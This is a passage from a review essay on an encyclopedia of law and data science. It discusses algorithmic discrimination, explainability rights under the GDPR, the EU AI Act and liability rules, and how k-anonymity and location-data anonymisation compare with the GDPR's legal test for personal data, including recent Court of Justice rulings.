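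As a result, no contributor clearly has the job of explaining discrimination itself. Berendt's draft refers readers to "the entry on discrimination" for when different treatment becomes discrimination, but the published contents list has no such entry. She may have fixed the reference before publication. Even so, the missing explanation matters because she treats direct discrimination in Europe as roughly the same as "disparate treatment" in the US. Weerts and colleagues point out that only the American concept requires an intention to discriminate. An employer whose software used applicants' sex by mistake could therefore be liable in Europe but not under that American rule.

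### Explaining automated decisions

Berendt connects discrimination to transparency because people can hardly challenge a decision if they cannot find out how the system reached it. One article she cites is by Malgieri, a contributor to the encyclopedia, and Comandé, its editor. In *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists* (2017), they argued that the GDPR entitles people to automated decisions they can understand. They were concerned that some algorithms are unintelligible even to the companies that use them.

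The article was part of a dispute over whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The GDPR mentions such a right only in a recital, a part of the preamble that guides interpretation but creates no rights by itself. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) rejected the common claim that the GDPR contains this right. *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (Selbst and Powles, 2017) replied that the right was not "illusory", because binding articles promise people "meaningful information" about automated decisions. The Court of Justice ruled on the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in 2025. According to *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* (Loredan, 2026), the judgment arguably confirmed a right to an explanation, as Comandé's side had argued.

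"Explainability", by Riccardo Guidotti, Fosca Giannotti and Pedreschi, covers the technical side in about eight pages. The entry is behind the paywall, but the three authors' earlier survey with colleagues is a main source for TAILOR's *Explainable AI* page. That page distinguishes between explaining a whole model, explaining a single result and building a transparent model from the start. A refused borrower mostly needs an explanation of the single result, whereas a regulator may need the whole model explained.

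It also shows why explanations are useful. In one experiment, researchers used 20 photographs to train a program to tell wolves from huskies, and every wolf picture had snow in the background. An explanation of the program's results revealed that it was detecting snow. But a company's explanation of a complex model may be accurate enough to satisfy engineers and still be too detailed for an ordinary customer to follow.

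### What happened to the laws Berendt expected

In 2020 Berendt expected new EU laws on AI and on liability, and hoped both would take account of algorithmic discrimination. She got most of what she wanted on AI with the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), which came into force in August 2024. It bans some uses, such as social scoring, and, according to Stanford MS&E 125, requires bias monitoring, data governance and human oversight for "high-risk" systems in areas such as employment, credit and education. The Act's duties start in stages, and the European Commission has moved to delay those for high-risk systems.

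Berendt had warned that algorithms can do serious harm without being AI. The Act does not really solve this problem, because its recitals exclude programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A crude hand-written screening program could therefore be exempt from the duties that apply to a sophisticated one, though ordinary discrimination law would still cover both.

The EU made less progress on liability. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove what caused their harm, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The EU did adopt a new Product Liability Directive in 2024, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so someone injured by a faulty medical program can use it. However, its recitals say that discrimination alone does not trigger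 liability, which excludes claims by job applicants rejected by a biased hiring program.

All of this came after the book, so Parziale's entry on liability predates both the failed directive and the successful one. According to Berendt, the entry gives details of a 2019 expert report for the Commission.

American law has moved in the other direction. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), a report by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, devotes a chapter to arguing that the order misunderstands the law. Readers of Matthews's entry, which explains disparate impact, now need to check who still enforces those rules.

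The contents list has no heading for generative AI, which is unsurprising because the book came out nine months before ChatGPT. Berendt wrote a seven-page entry on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, but only its heading is public.

Berendt's draft on discrimination is more current than its date suggests. She describes how language models learn from large collections of text to associate men with prestigious jobs, and how tools built on those models can inherit this bias. She also notes that Google's search box once completed "Women should" with suggestions such as "be slaves". Nobody loses a job or a loan because of such a suggestion, so a test like the 80% rule can't measure the harm. Berendt calls it representational harm because it spreads a demeaning picture of a group, and a chatbot can cause it in any conversation.

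## How the book treats data protection

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so its scope depends on what "anonymous" means. The encyclopedia covers the term from the perspectives of both data science and law in two neighbouring entries, "Anonymity", by three computer scientists, and "Anonymous Data", by Dalla Corte.

Both entries are behind the paywall, but Pratesi, Pellungrini and their colleague Monreale adapted parts of the encyclopedia for free web pages, including *k-anonymity* and *Data Anonymization (and Pseudonymization)*. The pages credit the book as a whole, so the text may come from "Anonymity", "Pseudonymization" or both. The legal discussion below relies on the GDPR and a draft of Bonavita and Comandé's "Mobility Data", not on Dalla Corte's entry.

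### Anonymity as a number

One of the most common measures of anonymity in computer science is k-anonymity, which Latanya Sweeney set out in 2002. It divides the columns of a table into quasi-identifiers and sensitive attributes. Quasi-identifiers are details that an outsider may already know about someone, such as age, sex and postcode. Sensitive attributes, such as a diagnosis, are what the publisher wants to protect. A table is k-anonymous if every record has the same quasi-identifiers as at least k−1 others. A k of 30 is better than a k of five because it hides each person in a group of at least 30 people rather than at least five.

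Suppose a clinic wants to publish five records. It has deleted the names, rounded the birth dates to decades and cut the postcodes to three digits.

| Record | Sex | Born | Postcode | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | 1970s | 561** | Lyme disease |
| 2 | F | 1970s | 561** | Hypertension |
| 3 | M | 1940s | 561** | Stroke |
| 4 | M | 1940s | 561** | Stroke |
| 5 | F | 1940s | 561** | Diabetes |

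An outsider cannot tell record 1 from record 2, or record 3 from record 4. But record 5 belongs to the only woman born in the 1940s, so a neighbour who knows that she went to this clinic can learn from the table that she has diabetes. The smallest group has one member, so k is 1 for the whole table.

The clinic could delete record 5, which computer scientists call suppression. It could also make the details coarser, which they call generalisation, for instance by removing the column for sex. Either change raises k to 2.

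Even with record 5 deleted, a colleague who knows that Bob is one of the two older patients learns his diagnosis, because both had strokes. The colleague doesn't need to know which record is his. Pratesi and colleagues call this a homogeneity attack and illustrate it with their own example of nine patients, though the birth dates do not quite match the explanation. Removing the column for sex protects Bob a little better, since he could then also be the patient with diabetes, but researchers could no longer use the table to compare strokes in men and women.

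### Anonymity as a legal threshold

Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, data are personal if the controller (the organisation in charge of the data) or anybody else could identify the person by "means reasonably likely to be used". The GDPR sets no numerical threshold for this test. Whoever assesses this has to consider objective factors such as the cost of identification, the time it takes and the available technology, so a dataset that is anonymous today may stop being anonymous when computers improve.

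The EU's Court of Justice applied a similar test in *Breyer* (2016), under the law that preceded the GDPR. A website operator stored visitors' internet addresses, but only the visitors' internet providers knew their names. The Court held that no single party needs to have all the identifying information. It also held that a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or if it takes disproportionate effort.

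Pratesi and colleagues come close to this test when they call a person anonymous if it is "reasonably hard" to attribute the data to them. But they also write that anonymous data do not allow re-identification "even with the use of additional information", which is a much stricter standard. Their text is an adaptation, and the published entries may be more careful.

Work published before the encyclopedia had also compared definitions in law and computer science. In *Anonymity*, Ricci (2013) compared European legal notions of anonymity with formal models from computer science and concluded that the differences called for joint research.

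### Where the two tests disagree

The clinic's table can pass the computer scientists' test and still contain personal data under Recital 26. If the clinic deletes record 5, adds the exact date of each stroke, and treats that date as a sensitive attribute rather than a quasi-identifier, the table still has a k of 2. But a colleague who remembers the day Bob collapsed at work can find his record in seconds.

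Conversely, a lawyer could reasonably call a table anonymous even when k is 1. Suppose the original five records are a random sample from a region where thousands of women were born in the 1940s. Nobody knows who is in the sample, and the clinic has destroyed its files. Record 5 is still unique, so k is still 1, but nobody has a realistic way to find the woman. A more cautious lawyer might object that Recital 26 mentions "singling out", but the recital treats that as a means of identifying a person, and someone can find a unique row without learning who it describes.

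In both cases the difference comes from what outsiders know. A computer scientist has to guess this when choosing the quasi-identifiers, and after that the calculation is mechanical. A lawyer has to reconsider it for each dataset and each likely recipient. The value of k is still useful evidence for the lawyer, since a k of 1 is a good reason to look more closely.

### Why location traces are hard to anonymise

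Choosing the quasi-identifiers is especially difficult with location data, because almost any place and time could be one. Bonavita and Comandé deal with this problem in an undated manuscript of *Mobility Data (knowledge discovery from)*. The manuscript mentions Covid-19 tracking apps and may differ from the published entry. Bonavita was at the Scuola Normale Superiore in Pisa and had worked on methods for analysing drivers' movements, so the entry pairs a lawyer with a data scientist.

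They define a trajectory as a sequence of points in space and time:

m = {(x₁, y₁, t₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ, tₙ)}, where t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ

Each x and y give a position, and each t gives the time. The points may come from a satellite receiver, Wi-Fi or, less precisely, the phone mast that handled a call. All of a person's trajectories make up their individual history.

To make such a history k-anonymous, a publisher would need at least k−1 other people with the same history. Several people may share a home building or an office, but few share both, and probably only one of those also swims on Tuesday evenings. The draft cites *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), in which de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points were enough to single out 95% of people in phone records covering 1.5 million. The publisher could blur the positions until people look alike, but the data would then be of little use to a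 city planner who needs to know which roads are busy at eight in the morning.

Replacing a person's name with a code in location data does little to hide their identity, because the places where they spend most nights and most working days usually reveal their home and workplace. Anyone with an address list can then find their name.

Bonavita and Comandé also explain that once the points are in order, an analyst can use a road map to turn them into routes, and that repeated routes reveal routines. The analyst then looks for stops. Most programs use the same threshold for everyone, for example counting any pause of more than 20 minutes as a stop. Bonavita and two colleagues developed a method that sets the threshold separately for each driver. On a drive from southern to northern Italy, it detected a stop of about 15 minutes, and a map showed that the driver was probably at a service area.

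The same method would find a stop at a clinic. Regular Friday visits to a mosque suggest a person's religion, and two people whose trajectories often coincide probably know each other.

### From location to health

The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, or sensitive data, which include information on health, religion and political opinions. Organisations may not process these unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent. Location is not one of these categories, but Bonavita and Comandé argue that the distinction is less clear than it looks, because location can reveal information that belongs to them. When location data allows conclusions about health, they call it "quasi-health data", a term from an earlier article by Malgieri and Comandé.

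The draft overstates what mobility data can reveal when it claims that they alone are enough to define anyone's state of health. Much of its evidence comes from smartwatches, which measure much more than location and still make plenty of mistakes. In one study the draft cites, a watch's motion sensor detected when seven people were eating with 66.7% precision, so a third of the moments it flagged were false alarms.

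The authors argue that a wrong guess can do as much harm as a correct one if a company acts on it. In their example, a company could infer from a driver's speeding that this person likes taking risks. If it finds several such drivers in one area, it could apply the same prediction to everyone with that postcode, including people it has never tracked. This argument is persuasive, and it explains why the authors care more about how a company uses data than about their legal category.

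As a remedy, they propose requiring a data protection impact assessment whenever a company uses inferred data in a model whose results have legal or similarly serious effects on people. The company would have to describe the processing, justify it, assess the risks and say how it will reduce them. They expect this to do more than the "right to reasonable inferences" proposed by Wachter and Mittelstadt, because people have little power over data that a company made anonymous before it built its model.

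One advantage of the proposal is that the GDPR already requires the assessment. But the company carries it out itself. The authors say that publishing the assessment would force companies to adopt safeguards, but they describe publication only as recommended. A company could also argue that it doesn't need an assessment because its data are anonymous, which would bring the dispute back to Recital 26.

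Bonavita and Comandé conclude that anonymity in a digital society is "a computational concept", and say that Recital 26 endorses this. This is only partly right, because computing power affects what an attacker can do, but under *Breyer* whether data are anonymous also depends on what the law allows, which calculation cannot settle.

### The ruling in *EDPS v SRB*

The Court of Justice returned to the question in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025, after the encyclopedia came out. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular for comments on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments, pseudonymised, to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the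 EU's own institutions, agreed with them, but the EU's General Court annulled its decision.

According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), the judges overturned the General Court's ruling and sent the case back. They held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it, and that pseudonymised data need not be personal data "in all cases and for every person". If Deloitte could not realistically identify who wrote the comments, they could be personal data for the SRB but not for Deloitte.

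That did not excuse the SRB. Its duty to inform people arose when it collected their comments, and it knew then who had written them. Similarly, a hospital that sends coded records to a university would still have to tell its patients where the records were going, even if the university fell outside the GDPR for those records.

Chiara (2025), in *Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection Law*, reads the judgment as support for the view that the same data can have a different legal status depending on who holds them. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) explains that the exception has limits, because the data remain personal for a recipient that has the key or can identify people by cross-checking other information. A company that buys location traces without the key would find the exception hard to use, since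 it can often work out who the people are from their homes and workplaces.

### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar idea to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the amendment, data would not necessarily count as personal for one organisation just because another could identify the person. The Commission said it was taking the Court's case law into account, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. The head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, replied that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

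The member states sided with Wiewiórowski. A leaked draft of February 2026 left out the new definition, and on 21 October the Council of the EU, which represents their governments, agreed a position that keeps the present definition. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the Council wants to add standards for pseudonymisation instead. The European Parliament had not agreed a position at that point. Its talks have since paused because of disputes inside its largest group, the centre-right EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026) by Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' organisation.

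The amendment therefore looks unlikely to pass in its original form, though Parliament could still revive it. Even if it fails, the Court's interpretation of the current definition still applies, so companies that receive pseudonymised data already have part of what the Commission proposed to give them.

The entries to check are "Pseudonymization", "Anonymous Data" and "Personal Data in the EU Legal System". Any that treats pseudonymised data as personal for everyone who holds them is out of date. The computer scientists' adapted text needs a correction where it rules out re-identification even with additional information, since it now matters who can realistically obtain that information. Their explanation of k-anonymity needs no change. Bonavita and Comandé's draft is still accurate in saying that the nature of personal data is "not an absolute one" and depends on the context.
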